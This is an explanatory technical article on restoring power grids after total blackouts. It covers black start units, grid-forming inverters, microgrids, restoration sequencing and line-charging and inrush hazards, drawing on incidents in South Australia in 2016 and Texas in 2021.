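# Black start, islanding and microgrids: restoring power without central control or AI

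## What black start, islanding and microgrids are

A black start is the process of restarting a power station, and then the grid, without outside power. Grid operators need it after a total blackout because most power stations cannot start without electricity for their pumps, fans and controls, which normally comes from the grid. A few generators and batteries, called black start units, can start from their own on-site energy and put voltage on a dead line, and operators use them to restart the other stations. Islanding occurs when part of a grid separates from the rest, deliberately or by accident, and runs on its own. A microgrid is a local group of loads and power sources with a clear boundary that can run connected to the grid or as an island, so it can keep a hospital or a village supplied during a wider blackout.

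Planning for black starts began after the blackout of 9 November 1965. A small power fluctuation tripped a line between New York State and Ontario, and within 20 minutes 30 million customers had lost power, some for up to 13 hours. Many stations had no power to restart, or even to shut down safely. The federal inquiry, quoted in *Hydropower Plants as Black Start Resources* (Gracia, O'Connor and colleagues, 2019), concluded that utilities had in many instances given "little thought" to this possibility.

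Modern grids can still collapse completely. In February 2025 a blackout reached about 98% of Chile's population, according to the International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2026* (2026). On 28 April 2025 the whole power system of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds.

### Power balance and frequency

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so at every instant generators have to put in what customers take out plus what is lost on the way. Any mismatch changes the speed of the generators' heavy rotors, which all turn in step. The rotors give up energy and slow down when there is too much load, and they absorb energy and speed up when there is too little. Their speed sets the frequency, which is the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second (60 hertz in North America, 50 in Europe), so frequency shows whether supply and demand match. *Balancing and Frequency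 Control* (2021), a training reference from NERC, the body that oversees reliability on the North American grid, compares frequency to the water level in a tank that pumps fill and customers drain.

How fast the level falls depends on the size of the tank. In the first moments after a loss of generation, before any control acts, the frequency changes at a rate of

df/dt = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the missing power (a negative number), S the combined rating of the running machines and H their inertia constant, which is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the rotors could supply full output. Suppose H is 4 seconds and a 100 MW generator trips. On a 60 Hz grid with 50,000 MW of machines running, frequency starts to fall by 0.015 Hz per second, which nobody would notice. On an island with 500 MW running it falls by 1.5 Hz per second, and the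 operator has perhaps a second or two before protective devices start disconnecting things. A grid in the early stages of restoration is an island of the second sort, or smaller. Most of the caution in restoration work comes from that arithmetic.

### Voltage and reactive power

Frequency is practically the same everywhere in a connected grid. Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through equipment, differs from place to place and depends mostly on reactive power.

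Motors, transformers and lines work by building up electric and magnetic fields, and in an alternating current system those fields grow and collapse with each cycle. The equipment draws energy to build the field and hands it back a fraction of a second later. This flow back and forth is reactive power. It does no useful work, but without it the voltage cannot hold. If V is the voltage, I the current and φ the angle by which the current lags behind the voltage, then in the simplest (single-phase) case

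real power P = V × I × cos φ, and reactive power Q = V × I × sin φ.

Engineers measure P in megawatts (MW) and Q in megavolt-amperes reactive (Mvar). A factory district that uses 100 MW with cos φ at 0.9 also draws about 48 Mvar, which a nearby source has to provide. Reactive power does not travel far on heavily loaded lines because too much of it is lost along the way, as staff at FERC, the US energy regulator, explained in *Principles for Efficient and Reliable Reactive Power Supply and Consumption* (2005). An area can therefore have plenty of megawatts within reach and still fail because it lacks Mvar.

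A capacitor bank is a cheap, static source of reactive power, but its output varies with the square of the voltage, so at 90% of normal voltage it delivers only 81% of its rating, just when the grid needs it. Generators and some power electronics are dynamic sources, which can quickly raise or lower their reactive output regardless of voltage. Too much reactive power is as dangerous as too little because it raises voltage until equipment disconnects to protect itself. This happened in the Iberian blackout. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, attributed the blackout to reactive power and voltage control and denied any lack of inertia, while the expert panel of ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, listed gaps in voltage control among several interacting causes.

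### Why power stations need power to start

A large coal-fired station needs a lot of electricity before it can generate any. It has to power the conveyors and pulverisers that prepare the fuel, the fans that force air into the boiler, the pumps that move cooling water, and the emission controls, sensors and safety systems. Most conventional generators also need some current to create the magnetic field in which the rotor turns, and without that field they produce no useful power.

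Gracia and colleagues give typical start-up needs as a share of a plant's full capacity:

| Type of plant | Start-up power, % of capacity | For a 500 MW plant |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 7 to 8 | 35 to 40 MW |
| Thermal (such as coal) | 7 to 8 | 35 to 40 MW |
| Gas turbine | 1.5 to 2 | 7.5 to 10 MW |
| Hydroelectric | 0.5 to 1 | 2.5 to 5 MW |

A small diesel generator can supply the power in the bottom row but can't sensibly supply that in the top two rows, so big thermal stations need outside power to start. Some plants also depend on other networks. A gas turbine needs pressure in the pipeline, and the compressors that maintain it often run on electricity. Nuclear stations come late in any restoration because they usually take several days to restart, and US safety rules forbid them to try while the grid is unstable. Their emergency diesel generators are there to keep a stopped reactor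 safe, and operators have to reserve the fuel for that.

### Grid-following and grid-forming inverters

A solar farm ordinarily can't start a dead grid, even though its panels need no pumps or pulverisers. Panels and batteries produce direct current, which an inverter, a set of fast electronic switches, converts to alternating current. Most wind turbines now use power electronics for a similar purpose. The great majority of these inverters are grid-following. *Grid-Forming Inverter-Based Resource Research Landscape* (Bahrani, Ravanji and colleagues, 2024) explains that such an inverter measures the voltage at its terminals, extracts the angle and frequency of the wave, calculates the current that would deliver the desired power in step with that wave, and injects it. Without grid voltage, the inverter has nothing to measure and shuts down, so the solar farm can't supply nearby houses even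 in full sun.

A grid-forming inverter produces its own voltage wave and adjusts the wave's frequency and height according to how much real and reactive power it is delivering. The UNIFI Consortium's *UNIFI Specifications for Grid-Forming Inverter-Based Resources* (2024), which American laboratories, universities and manufacturers drew up, defines these inverters by how they behave just after a disturbance. For roughly the first five cycles, less than a tenth of a second, a grid-forming inverter holds its internal voltage nearly constant and lets the current change, whereas a conventional grid-following inverter holds its current and relies on other sources to set the voltage. The consortium concedes that newer grid-following designs respond so fast that the two types are harder to tell apart. The distinction is still clear when a network is dead, because only a source that can make its own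 voltage can energise it.

A plant needs more than grid-forming control to perform a black start. When a transformer or motor first receives voltage, it can draw up to ten times its normal current, and the switches in an inverter tolerate very little overload. Designers have to plan for this from the outset, often with a bigger installation, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Grid-Forming Inverters* (2026). The current UNIFI specification, published in February 2026, therefore sorts grid-forming equipment into four tiers. Hoke's *Grid Forming vs. Grid Following Batteries* (2026) describes them: the first only supports voltage, the second can survive briefly as an island, the third can run an island for longer, and the fourth can also black start. The example given for the fourth tier is a battery.

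Grid-forming plants are still few. Hoke cites an industry tracker that lists 72 in operation worldwide, 51 of them batteries, and 24 more planned. But the trend is clear enough to make some older advice outdated. In 2019, Gracia and colleagues judged local batteries too small to start power stations and noted that nobody was using battery storage for black start.

### Islands and microgrids

An electrical island is a grid of any size that runs at its own frequency. NERC treats the four major interconnections of North America, each spanning a province, a state or half a continent, as independent islands. A valley cut off by a storm with one hydro station running is also an island. In each case, generation inside the boundary has to match load inside it, because no help can come from outside.

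An accidental island holds whatever sources and customers happened to be on the same side of the break, and it often fails within seconds because supply and demand don't match. A microgrid's designers choose its sources and loads in advance. They need at least one source that can set voltage and frequency, enough capacity for the loads they mean to keep, and a switch at the boundary. A neighbourhood with rooftop solar and ordinary grid-following inverters can't run as an island on its own, even with a switch at its boundary, because those inverters can't set voltage and frequency.

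The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory suggests in *Black Start* that microgrids could help start a larger system from the bottom up, as well as supplying their own customers. Utilities would first have to test that the microgrids can energise the equipment as a restoration plan assumes.

### The restoration sequence

After a total blackout, operators first find out what has failed and what still works. They start the black start units, which power their own stations' equipment and then energise the lines and transformers leading to the next station to be started (the cranking path). As more generators come on, operators reconnect customers in steps small enough for the running generators to handle (load pickup). They may build several islands this way at once. When two neighbouring islands are stable, operators match their voltage, frequency and phase (synchronising) and close the switch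 between them. They repeat this until all the islands are joined into one grid.

### The levels of control

Decisions about all this happen at four levels, and the practical difference between them is how far information has to travel before anything moves.

When a generator trips on a healthy grid, the first responses come from devices that need no signal from elsewhere. Spinning rotors automatically give up some of their energy. Within seconds, governors, the speed controllers on each turbine, sense the lower frequency and open the valves, much as cruise control adds fuel on a hill. Grid-forming inverters adjust in a comparable way through droop, a local rule by which a source lowers its frequency as its output rises, so that several sources share a load without exchanging messages. If frequency keeps falling, relays disconnect blocks of customers, some within a fraction of a second. These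 responses don't fully restore the frequency, because governors stop its fall but leave it somewhat low.

The plant is the next level up. Its operators and plant controller select which units run, start the pumps and fans, and divide a power or voltage target among the machines. In a solar or wind farm, the plant controller sends commands to many inverters, typically over a second or more.

The control centre acts next and monitors the whole area. It uses SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) to operate switches remotely and collect measurements, typically every two to six seconds. Its energy management system (EMS) uses these data to analyse the grid. One EMS function, automatic generation control, returns frequency to normal over the following minutes by signalling chosen generators to raise or lower output. Meanwhile, human operators arrange reserves for the next few hours.

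AI coordination, where it exists, is a fourth level above these or a component inside one of them. It means that a learned model or AI agent makes or proposes decisions on switching, dispatch or settings. Its present role is modest at ERCOT, the main Texas grid operator. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning that improves forecasts and gives operators real-time recommendations, but the operators make the decisions. Recommendations still count as AI coordination because staff can come to rely on advice as easily as on commands.

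### Fixed-logic automation and AI coordination

Even without AI, a modern grid needs automation. Telephones are useful, but no modern grid could run for long on telephones and hand-operated switches alone. A short circuit can wreck equipment before anyone reaches a control panel, and governors correct frequency faster than an operator could read it. Governors and relays are fixed-logic automation, which means they follow set rules and do not learn or plan. An engineer can write down the rule, work out what the device will do for a given input, and test that it does so.

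Being digital, or central, doesn't make a system AI. Automatic generation control runs on the control centre's computers, yet its core is a short sum. Leaving out small corrections, the area's error in megawatts is

(actual export − scheduled export) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

where B, a negative number, states how much the area should help for each tenth of a hertz. In NERC's own example an area has arranged to import 300 MW and is importing 310, frequency stands at 60.01 Hz, and B is −50. The error is −10 + 5, or −5 MW, so the area should generate 5 MW more. Losing the control centre's computers would take this function away and leave every governor working. Switching off a forecasting model would leave both.

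Some equipment is harder to classify as either fixed-logic automation or AI coordination. Bahrani and colleagues report research on grid-forming inverters that retune themselves as the strength of the surrounding grid changes. Such an inverter is fixed-logic automation if it follows a published formula, but AI coordination if a learned model picks the settings, even though the model works inside a single device. Because no control centre is involved, a search for AI only in control rooms would miss it.

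An independent restoration path is a series of steps that operators can complete, with every AI system switched off, to restore power to the loads on a dead grid. Relays, governors and droop controls, which follow fixed logic, stay on. They can also fail, as some of Chile's automatic defence schemes did in 2025, so operators still have to verify that the fixed logic works.

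## Starting the first generator without outside power

Every independent restoration path begins at a station that can start without outside power. In the United States, that is usually a gas turbine or a hydro plant. Hydro makes up only about 10% of American generating capacity, but by Gracia and colleagues' count it provides 35 to 40% of the units that owners maintain and test for black start. Hydro suits this role because the water is already behind the dam and very little has to happen before it can turn a turbine.

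### The start of a hydro plant

When a hydro station is shut down and has no outside power, its only electricity comes from batteries and perhaps a diesel generator. Many dams already have one because US dam safety rules require an emergency generator that can open the spillway gates. The one at Davis Dam delivers 500 kW. Gracia and colleagues think these generators are often large enough to start a turbine too, if the owner adds the necessary wiring and breakers.

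Staff first set the station's internal switches so that this small supply reaches the equipment needed for the start: controls, protection, communications, the pumps that lubricate the bearings and the oil pumps that move the water gates. The battery has to last through the whole sequence. Ojo, Alam and colleagues (2024), in *Hydropower Black Start*, a guidebook from two US national laboratories, calculate its size as

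capacity = P × t / (initial charge − final charge)

where P is the power the equipment draws, t the time in hours, and the two charges are fractions of a full battery. If the equipment draws 40 kW for three hours and the battery may run from 90% down to 30%, it needs a capacity of 120 / 0.6, or 200 kWh.

The operators then let water into the turbine through the wicket gates, a ring of adjustable vanes, and the governor brings the shaft up to the speed that gives 60 or 50 Hz. The first unit on a dead grid has no other machines to share load with, so Ojo and colleagues set its droop to zero, which means that when a new load slows the shaft, the governor keeps opening the gates until the speed returns to its target. To do this, the governor needs a speed sensor, a gate position sensor and a valve that can hold the gates anywhere between open and shut.

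How strongly the governor should react depends on the water. The column of water in the supply pipe takes time to speed up, and a governor that reacts too hard will still be opening the gates when its earlier correction arrives. The guidebook's starting value for the proportional gain, which is the strength of the response to a given speed error, is

Kp = 0.8 × Tm / Tw

where Tw is the time the water takes to reach its design flow and Tm is twice the inertia constant H. With H at 3 seconds and Tw at 1.5 seconds, the gain is 3.2. If the water takes 3 seconds, the gain has to fall to 1.6, and the governor corrects each dip in frequency more gently.

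The rotor also needs direct current in its field winding. Some smaller generators, up to about 10 MVA, have a permanent-magnet machine on the same shaft that supplies this current as soon as the shaft turns. Larger hydro generators mostly use static exciters, which are power electronics with no moving parts and need a battery or a diesel generator to start. In a process called field flashing, the battery sends a burst of current through the winding. The voltage then builds up, and the automatic voltage regulator brings it to its set value. In the laboratories' simulations of a 25 MW plant, a static exciter kept the machine steadier than a rotating exciter did as load was added in 10% steps, though both did well enough with the right settings.

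The generator now runs at the right speed and voltage but supplies nothing outside the station. The last step is to close the breaker to the busbar, the heavy conductor that links the station's generators to its lines. A sync-check relay normally allows this only if the busbar is live and in step with the generator. In a black start the busbar is dead, so the relay keeps the breaker from closing. Ojo and colleagues recommend a second relay that allows closing onto a dead busbar, and a switch to select it. Otherwise, staff have to bypass the protection by hand during an emergency. The guidebook also recommends widening the frequency limits at which another relay trips the generator, for example to 57 and 63 Hz, because the first loads cause large swings. Once the breaker closes and stays closed, the busbar is live and the station can start its other units from it.

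Older plants can lack several of these things. When the US Army Corps of Engineers prepared Cougar Dam, which has two 15 MVA units, for black start in 2020, part of the obstacle was the Bonneville Power Administration's 115 kV line outside the plant. Relays on that line blocked any connection unless they first measured a voltage. Bonneville gave written instructions for disabling them during the test. Disabling them created a risk that a three-phase short circuit would not trip the line. Staff bypassed the sync-check contact with a jumper wire, kept in touch by satellite phone and held the load below 4 MW.

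At the small Felt plant in 2023, the old controls could not adjust the wicket gates finely. Engineers fitted a proportional valve, new sensors and programmable controllers, all fixed-logic automation, and the plant then supplied an electrical island. But the station batteries were too small to power the auxiliary equipment through the whole start. Nobody would notice this in normal operation, when the grid powers that equipment. A contact in the exciter also burnt out after a short circuit at a rented transformer.

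### How a gas turbine differs

A gas turbine needs another machine to spin its shaft before it can run on its own, because it burns fuel in compressed air and its compressor sits on the same shaft. A diesel engine can turn the shaft directly, or a diesel generator can power an electric starting motor. Based on the percentages in Gracia and colleagues' table, a 48 MW gas turbine needs roughly 0.7 to 1 MW to start, two or three times as much as a hydro unit of the same size. After that, the steps are much the same as for hydro: operators bring the shaft to speed, supply the field current and connect the generator to a dead busbar.

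The pipeline supplying a gas turbine can lose pressure in the same blackout, so some owners store oil on site and equip the turbine to burn either fuel. This helps only if the turbine can start on oil. Starting on gas and then switching to oil does not prove that it can, so FERC, NERC and Regional Entities' *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023) recommends start-up tests run entirely on the backup fuel.

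Local rules determine how much fuel is enough. Gracia and colleagues put the general minimum at enough fuel to run at half output for half a day, and preferably for three or four days. When they compared American grid operators in 2019, California's required more than 12 hours of fuel and a start within 10 minutes. ERCOT in Texas preferred 72 hours of fuel but allowed six hours for the start.

### The choices compared

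Batteries, wind farms and links to neighbouring grids can also provide the first voltage. The table lists them alongside hydro and gas, with example sizes because none of these sources comes in a standard size.

| Source | Example size | Start time | Fuel or energy reserve | Repeat attempts | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydro | 15 to 53 MVA per unit in US retrofits | As little as 10 minutes | Reservoir, except in severe drought | Several | Often far from cities |
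| Gas turbine with diesel starter | 45 to 48 MW per unit in South Australia and Texas | Usually under an hour | Pipeline gas, or oil stored on site | Limited by the starter's supply and the stored fuel | Gas supply can fail with the grid |
| Battery with grid-forming inverter | 0.1 MW in a laboratory, 30 MW on a test platform | Seconds to tens of seconds | The charge its owner holds back | Limited by that charge | Little current above its rating |
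| Wind farm with grid-forming inverters | More than a few MW | Depends on the wind | None without storage | Possible while the wind lasts | Calm or excessive wind |
| DC link | The rating of the link | Depends on switching at both ends | The neighbouring grid | Many, while the neighbour has power | Some links need voltage at both ends |

Hydro does well in almost every column, but hydro plants have to be built where the water is. In 2017 the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric listed the distance between its hydro units and its main load centres as a restoration risk. A battery can be installed beside the power station it is meant to start. However, its owner earns money by charging and discharging it every day, so it may be empty when a blackout comes unless a contract reserves part of the charge. The reserve can be small if it only has to start the power station and not supply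 a town. If a gas turbine takes 1 MW for half an hour to start, each attempt uses 0.5 MWh, and a reserve of 4 MWh covers eight attempts.

A contract with a wind farm can't guarantee that there will be wind when a black start is needed. Gracia and colleagues accepted that a large wind farm with suitable inverters could perform a black start, but said planners should not count on it. Grid operators have also kept wind farms out of the early stages of restoration because the farms' changing output disturbs frequency and voltage.

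A DC link can bring in power from a grid that is still running if the converter at the blacked-out end can create its own voltage. The Murraylink connection between Victoria and South Australia couldn't do this in the 2016 blackout because it needs a live AC supply at both ends. The ordinary AC lines from Victoria don't need this, and they eventually carried the power used to restart South Australia's large power stations.

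### Tests of batteries and wind farms

*Black Start with Inverter-Based Resources* (Burroughs, Klauber and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which staff of the Lawrence Livermore and Idaho national laboratories compared a battery with a diesel generator on an experimental microgrid. Each source had to energise more than 1.75 miles of medium-voltage line, over 400 kVA of transformers and a 10 kW load. The diesel generator, rated at 200 kVA, reached full voltage before connecting to the dead network, and its current peaked at over 200 amperes. The battery, rated at 110 kW and 140 kVA, was connected from the start and raised the voltage from zero over several seconds. Its current stayed below 70 amperes, even though the transformers' combined rating was about three times its own.

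In this soft start, the battery could bring up the network along with a load of only about a third of the battery's rated power. Once running, it could take further load steps as large as its full rating, and it also started three motors totalling 50 horsepower. The team then made the battery imitate the diesel by closing a switch at full voltage. The current jumped to around 350 amperes, and the start succeeded with a light load but failed with 100 kW connected.

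A restoration crew has to connect the transformers and lines to the battery before it starts, whereas a diesel generator or hydro unit starts alone and picks them up afterwards. Crews who follow a switching plan written for a diesel or hydro unit could trip the battery. The battery was at a slight disadvantage in the comparison because it had the smaller rating, but Burroughs and colleagues still judge that a diesel generator of similar power can start larger loads directly.

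The microgrid also had three household solar inverters. When a 100 kW load came on, the one with wide trip limits kept running, while the two with default settings disconnected. The sources ran on ordinary commercial controllers and staff switched the loads by hand, so the result did not depend on AI coordination.

CSIRO's *Topic 5* (2025), a progress report from an Australian research programme, summarises earlier computer simulations of larger networks, in which grid-forming batteries did better than conventional generators as black start sources. The batteries' main shortcoming was too little reactive power to support the voltage. The researchers recommended at least 1 MVA of grid-forming capacity for every 10 MVA of grid-following inverters that connected during restoration. Newer simulations in the programme suggest that a battery's inverter should be able to carry at least 1.2 times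 its rated current. They also indicate that if the DC voltage on the battery side settles too slowly, the inverter produces a distorted wave and the black start may fail.

The standards don't cover that risk. According to Sandia's *Presentation shares benefits, challenges of grid-forming battery energy storage systems*, they cover the grid side of the inverter but not the battery side. As of December 2025, the Australian team had yet to run most of its hardware tests. It had also scheduled a separate study of AI coordination between islands.

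Sungrow, a Chinese maker of inverters and batteries, has tested at larger scale on a 30 MW platform it built at Hefei to reproduce extreme grid conditions. Energy-Storage.news' *Sungrow’s grid-forming PCS achieves 19-second black start* reports that the company's battery system established voltage within 19 seconds, then restarted the facility and restored its loads without outside support. The certification firm TÜV Rheinland witnessed the tests, which is good evidence that the reported time is accurate. But Sungrow designed the platform as well as the battery, and a purpose-built site is easier to restart than a public network with old transformers and several owners.

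In a field test at Quzhou in eastern China, a local branch of the utility State Grid and a provincial research institute disconnected their test equipment completely from the main grid. A grid-forming battery system then built up voltage and frequency from zero within tens of seconds and started nearby power sources, according to Xinhua's *스스로 복구하는 전력망, 中 저장성, 새로운 블랙 스타트 기술 테스트 성공* (2026), a Korean-language report by the Chinese state news agency. The report gives no megawatt figures, so the test is evidence that the method works outside a laboratory, but not of how large a station or network it could start.

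Burroughs and colleagues note that in a field demonstration in the Imperial Irrigation District in southern California, a battery supplied the power to start the gas-fired plant next to it. This is perhaps the most practical use of a battery in a black start, because the battery only has to start one plant, which then energises the grid.

The other demonstration was part of Distributed ReStart, a British project on restoring the grid from smaller local sources. In the trial at the Dersalloch wind farm in Scotland, grid-forming inverters enabled the farm to create a voltage and energise parts of the transmission system at 132 kV and 275 kV. The trial could not show whether the farm would be available in a real blackout, because that depends on the weather at the time.

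### South Australia, September 2016

Units that have passed their tests can still fail when an operator calls on them. South Australia lost its entire supply at 4.18 pm on 28 September 2016, after tornadoes brought down transmission lines and a series of protective trips followed. About 850,000 customers lost power. *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), the inquiry report by the grid operator AEMO, describes AEMO's attempt to restart the state.

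AEMO had contracts with two black start providers. At 4.30 pm it agreed with the transmission company to start the Quarantine gas-fired station and, at the same time, bring in power from Victoria over the AC interconnector. Both were meant to supply the large power stations at Torrens Island. AEMO called on Quarantine at 4.37 pm, and by 5.13 pm a limited supply had reached Torrens Island, but it never became a full supply. The inquiry attributed the failure to the switching sequence, the order in which staff connected the equipment. The owners have since changed and tested the sequence.

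Power from Victoria reached Torrens Island at 6.28 pm, and AEMO stopped trying to use Quarantine soon afterwards. It estimated that a successful start at Quarantine would have let the large generating units begin restarting about an hour earlier. The delay would have been far longer without the second plan, which was to bring in power from Victoria.

At Mintaro, the other contracted station, the emergency diesel generator tripped soon after starting. This did not delay the restoration, because Mintaro could not have restarted the large Torrens Island units by itself. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Fact sheet* records that AEMO did not call on Mintaro that day and would not have done so. South Australia therefore effectively had one black start provider rather than two, at least for the most important job. Staff also failed to start a third station, Dry Creek, because of faults in the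 switchboards that supplied its auxiliary equipment.

Port Lincoln had three local generators, under a separate agreement, to supply the town whenever its transmission line was out. All three passed test runs on 27 September, the day before the blackout. They started on request, and the town had power again by 7.15 pm. Five and a half hours later two of them tripped, and operators had to shut down the third because it could not hold a steady frequency alone. The owner blamed the extreme rain, wind and lightning, and later added monitoring for moisture in a transformer's terminal box.

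Operators in Portugal and Chile also had failed starts in 2025. In South Australia, at least, the faults were mostly unrelated, involving a switching order at one station and a diesel generator or a switchboard at others. When faults are unrelated, having a second or third unit makes it more likely that at least one will start.

### Texas, February 2021

Texas came close to needing its black start units in February 2021, when Winter Storm Uri froze equipment across the state. ERCOT, the grid operator, avoided a total blackout by cutting customers off in rotation, though many of those outages lasted for days. The storm still tested whether the black start units would have been available.

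The Texas grid had 28 black start units, all with natural gas as their primary fuel, and 82% of them, or about 23, suffered an outage or some other reduction during the February 2021 storm. The news article *Texas power grid too reliant on natural gas* reports these figures from the official inquiry, FERC, NERC and Regional Entities' *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (November 2021).

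The 23 units were not necessarily all out at once, and a unit at reduced output might still have been able to start. But the American-Statesman's *Texans pay millions for units that can restart power grid*, which used contracts obtained from ERCOT, found that a contracted unit at the W.A. Parish station shut down during the hours when the grid nearly collapsed. Several units at the Braunig station, including a contracted one of 48 MW, were out at nearly the same time.

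In a 2023 follow-up study of black start in Texas, FERC, NERC and the regional reliability bodies found that ERCOT had a defined process for procuring black start units and had checked by simulation that it had enough of them, but that the units had little fuel diversity. In most cases, according to a passage of the study quoted in EUCI's *Coordination of Texas electric and natural gas sectors key*, gas "cannot be produced, processed, or transported without electricity". The units meant to restore power therefore depended on a fuel supply that usually needed power too. A simulation that assumes the fuel will arrive cannot detect this problem.

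Gas-fired black start units can depend on gas facilities that themselves need electricity. In a study, FERC, NERC and Regional Entities make several voluntary recommendations for breaking this loop. They ask planners to look for single points of failure at each unit, include off-site gas storage in their plans, and consider batteries and DC links alongside gas turbines. They also ask for a joint restoration plan with the gas industry, so that the facilities supplying black start units get their own power back early.

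### Failures with a shared cause

A small calculation shows how much the difference between South Australia and Texas matters. Suppose a region has three black start units and each starts with probability 0.9. If their failures are independent, all three fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, so the chance that at least one starts is

1 − 0.1³ = 0.999.

Now suppose that all three burn gas from the same pipeline, and that 5% of the time the supply is frozen and none of them can start. In the other 95% of cases they behave as before. The chance of at least one start becomes

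0.95 × 0.999 ≈ 0.949,

or about 0.95. The risk of having no start at all has risen from one in a thousand to one in twenty. A fourth unit on the same pipeline would hardly help, because even a hundred of them could not raise the figure above 0.95.

Replacing one gas turbine with a hydro unit of the same reliability cuts the risk that nothing starts to roughly an eighth of what it was, without adding a unit. The hydro unit still starts nine times out of ten when the gas is frozen, so the chance that nothing starts is 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.006. The chance of at least one start is 0.994.

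During a blackout, the chance of frozen gas may be far higher than 5%, because the cold that freezes the pipeline can also bring down the grid. If the gas were frozen in a third of the region's blackouts, the three gas turbines would provide a start only about two times in three. Other shared causes could disable several units at once in any weather, such as identical relay settings or a switching procedure with the same mistake copied into every station's manual.

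## Energising lines and picking up load

With one unit running and its busbar live, the operator has to carry that voltage to the next power station, start it, and connect enough customers for both stations to supply. The first generator is small compared with the network it has to energise, so every switch the operator closes disturbs the voltage, the frequency or both. If the disturbance trips the generator, the operator has to start the sequence again with less charge in the station batteries.

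### Clearing the network and building the cranking path

Many breakers are still closed after a blackout, so energising a busbar would connect every line, transformer and customer still attached to it all at once. Staff therefore open breakers first, either throughout a dead substation or only around the equipment they mean to use. PJM (2026), which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, instructs operators in its restoration manual to open all the line breakers on a dead 500 kV busbar before energising it.

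This switching uses up stored energy. According to PJM, a common standard for a substation battery is eight hours of supply with enough energy to operate each device once. Breakers insulated with SF6 gas can stop working sooner, after one to six hours without AC power, as the gas falls below its working temperature or pressure. Air-operated breakers can't close once their air pressure has dropped too far. Operators therefore try to restore AC supply to the substations along the path before the breakers they need next stop working.

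Before energising anything, staff also disconnect the capacitor banks, because these would raise the voltage, and connect reactors, coils that absorb reactive power. PJM keeps transmission capacitors disconnected until about 40% of the system's load is back. It wants the main and backup protection relays in service on its highest-voltage lines, and where possible it sends people to confirm the breaker positions and look for damage.

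The operator then energises the path one section at a time, typically starting with the transformer at the black start station, followed by the first line, the busbar at its far end and the next line. After each step, the operator waits for the voltage to settle and checks how much reactive power the generator is supplying or absorbing. At the end of the path, staff energise the transformer that feeds the next station's auxiliary equipment and begin starting its pumps and fans. PJM puts this cranking power ahead of reconnecting more customers, and gives priority to stations still hot enough to return to service within four hours. Operators still reconnect some customers early because the generator and the lines need load to stay stable.

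### Voltage rise on lightly loaded lines

A power line behaves like a long capacitor, because its conductors and the ground form two plates with air between them. It produces reactive power whenever it is live, whether or not it carries any load. The amount, known as line charging, is

Q = V² × B

where V is the voltage and B the line's susceptance, a measure of how readily its capacitance carries alternating current. If V is in kilovolts and B in siemens, Q comes out in Mvar.

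A 400 kV line with a susceptance of 4 microsiemens per kilometre has a total susceptance B of 0.0004 siemens over 100 km, so it produces 400² × 0.0004, or 64 Mvar. At 220 kV, with 2.8 microsiemens per kilometre, the same length produces 220² × 0.00028, or about 14 Mvar. PJM's planning figures for overhead lines agree fairly well with this, at about 19 Mvar per 100 km at 230 kV, 50 at 345 kV and 106 at 500 kV. Underground cable produces far more. At 230 kV it produces 5 to 15 Mvar per mile, against 0.3 for an overhead line, so a cranking path through a city can be harder to energise than a much longer one across country.

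On a busy grid, the current in a line builds magnetic fields that use up much of this reactive power. In a black start the line is nearly empty, so the generator has to absorb the charging by running with a weak magnetic field. A 100 MVA hydro unit can usually absorb less than 64 Mvar. Past a certain point, the line's current magnetises the machine and the voltage regulator loses control. This is called self-excitation. Hu and Bisewski, in *Simulations for Validation of a Black Start Restoration Plan using PSCAD*, calculated that a black start generator of about 13 MW would reach this point with 5.85 Mvar of line charging, or 45% of its rating. The voltage could then in theory rise to two to four times normal. The lines in their plan were too short for this to happen, but at the same ratio a 100 MVA unit would reach the limit at around 45 Mvar.

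The voltage rise depends on the strength of the source, measured by its short-circuit power, which is the power that would flow into a short circuit at that point. Suppose the hydro unit and its transformer can deliver 300 MVA of short-circuit power. Before the regulator reacts, connecting the line multiplies the voltage by about 1 / (1 − Q / 300), where Q is the reactive power the line produces, in Mvar.

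| | 100 km at 400 kV | 100 km at 220 kV |
|---|---|---|
| Charging at full voltage | 64 Mvar | 14 Mvar |
| Charging at 90% voltage | 52 Mvar | 11 Mvar |
| Voltage before the regulator reacts | 127% of normal | 105% of normal |

PJM allows voltages between 90 and 105% of nominal during restoration. The 220 kV line stays just within that range, while the 400 kV line is far outside it. A cranking path therefore often uses a lower-voltage line even where a higher-voltage one runs alongside it. A 220 kV line can still carry the few tens of megawatts that a large station needs to start.

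An operator who has to use the 400 kV line can lower its voltage to reduce charging and connect equipment to absorb some of the rest. Charging varies with the square of the voltage, so energising the line at 90% of normal voltage cuts it by almost a fifth. A reactor rated at 50 Mvar would absorb about 40 Mvar at that voltage, leaving about 11 Mvar for the generator to absorb. PJM uses both methods. Its operators lower the sending end of a 500 kV line to 475 kV or less, which reduces charging by about 10%, and connect at least 20 MW of load for every mile of 500 kV line they energise.

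In its contracts, the British grid operator, NESO, requires a black start provider to be able to absorb at least 50 Mvar while delivering no real power (*Restoration Technical Requirements and Specification*, 2025). That would be enough to absorb the reactive power produced by about 78 km of the 400 kV line in the example without a reactor.

An operator can recognise the hazard by high voltage, usually highest at the open far end of the line, and by a generator absorbing increasing amounts of reactive power. Energising another line would make both worse.

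### Transformer inrush

Transformers can cause the opposite problem. Their iron cores often stay partly magnetised after the power fails. If the breaker closes at the wrong point in the voltage cycle, the new magnetic flux adds to the old and the core saturates. The winding then draws a burst of current several times its rating, nearly all of it reactive, which fades over seconds. Timmermann, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Load Behavior During Power Restoration*, identify the moment of closing and the leftover magnetism as the main influences on the size of this burst.

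Inrush causes a sudden dip in voltage, followed by a recovery. Hu and Bisewski simulated closing the switch at the worst moment, with strong leftover magnetism in the transformer. The largest dip was 36%, when a black start generator energised its own step-up transformer. A dip this large could disconnect load already on the busbar. Staff can avoid it by connecting the transformer before starting the generator, so that the voltage on both rises together from zero. This doesn't work for transformers further along the path, where PJM recommends certain types of switch that tend to connect near the peak of the voltage wave, when inrush is smallest.

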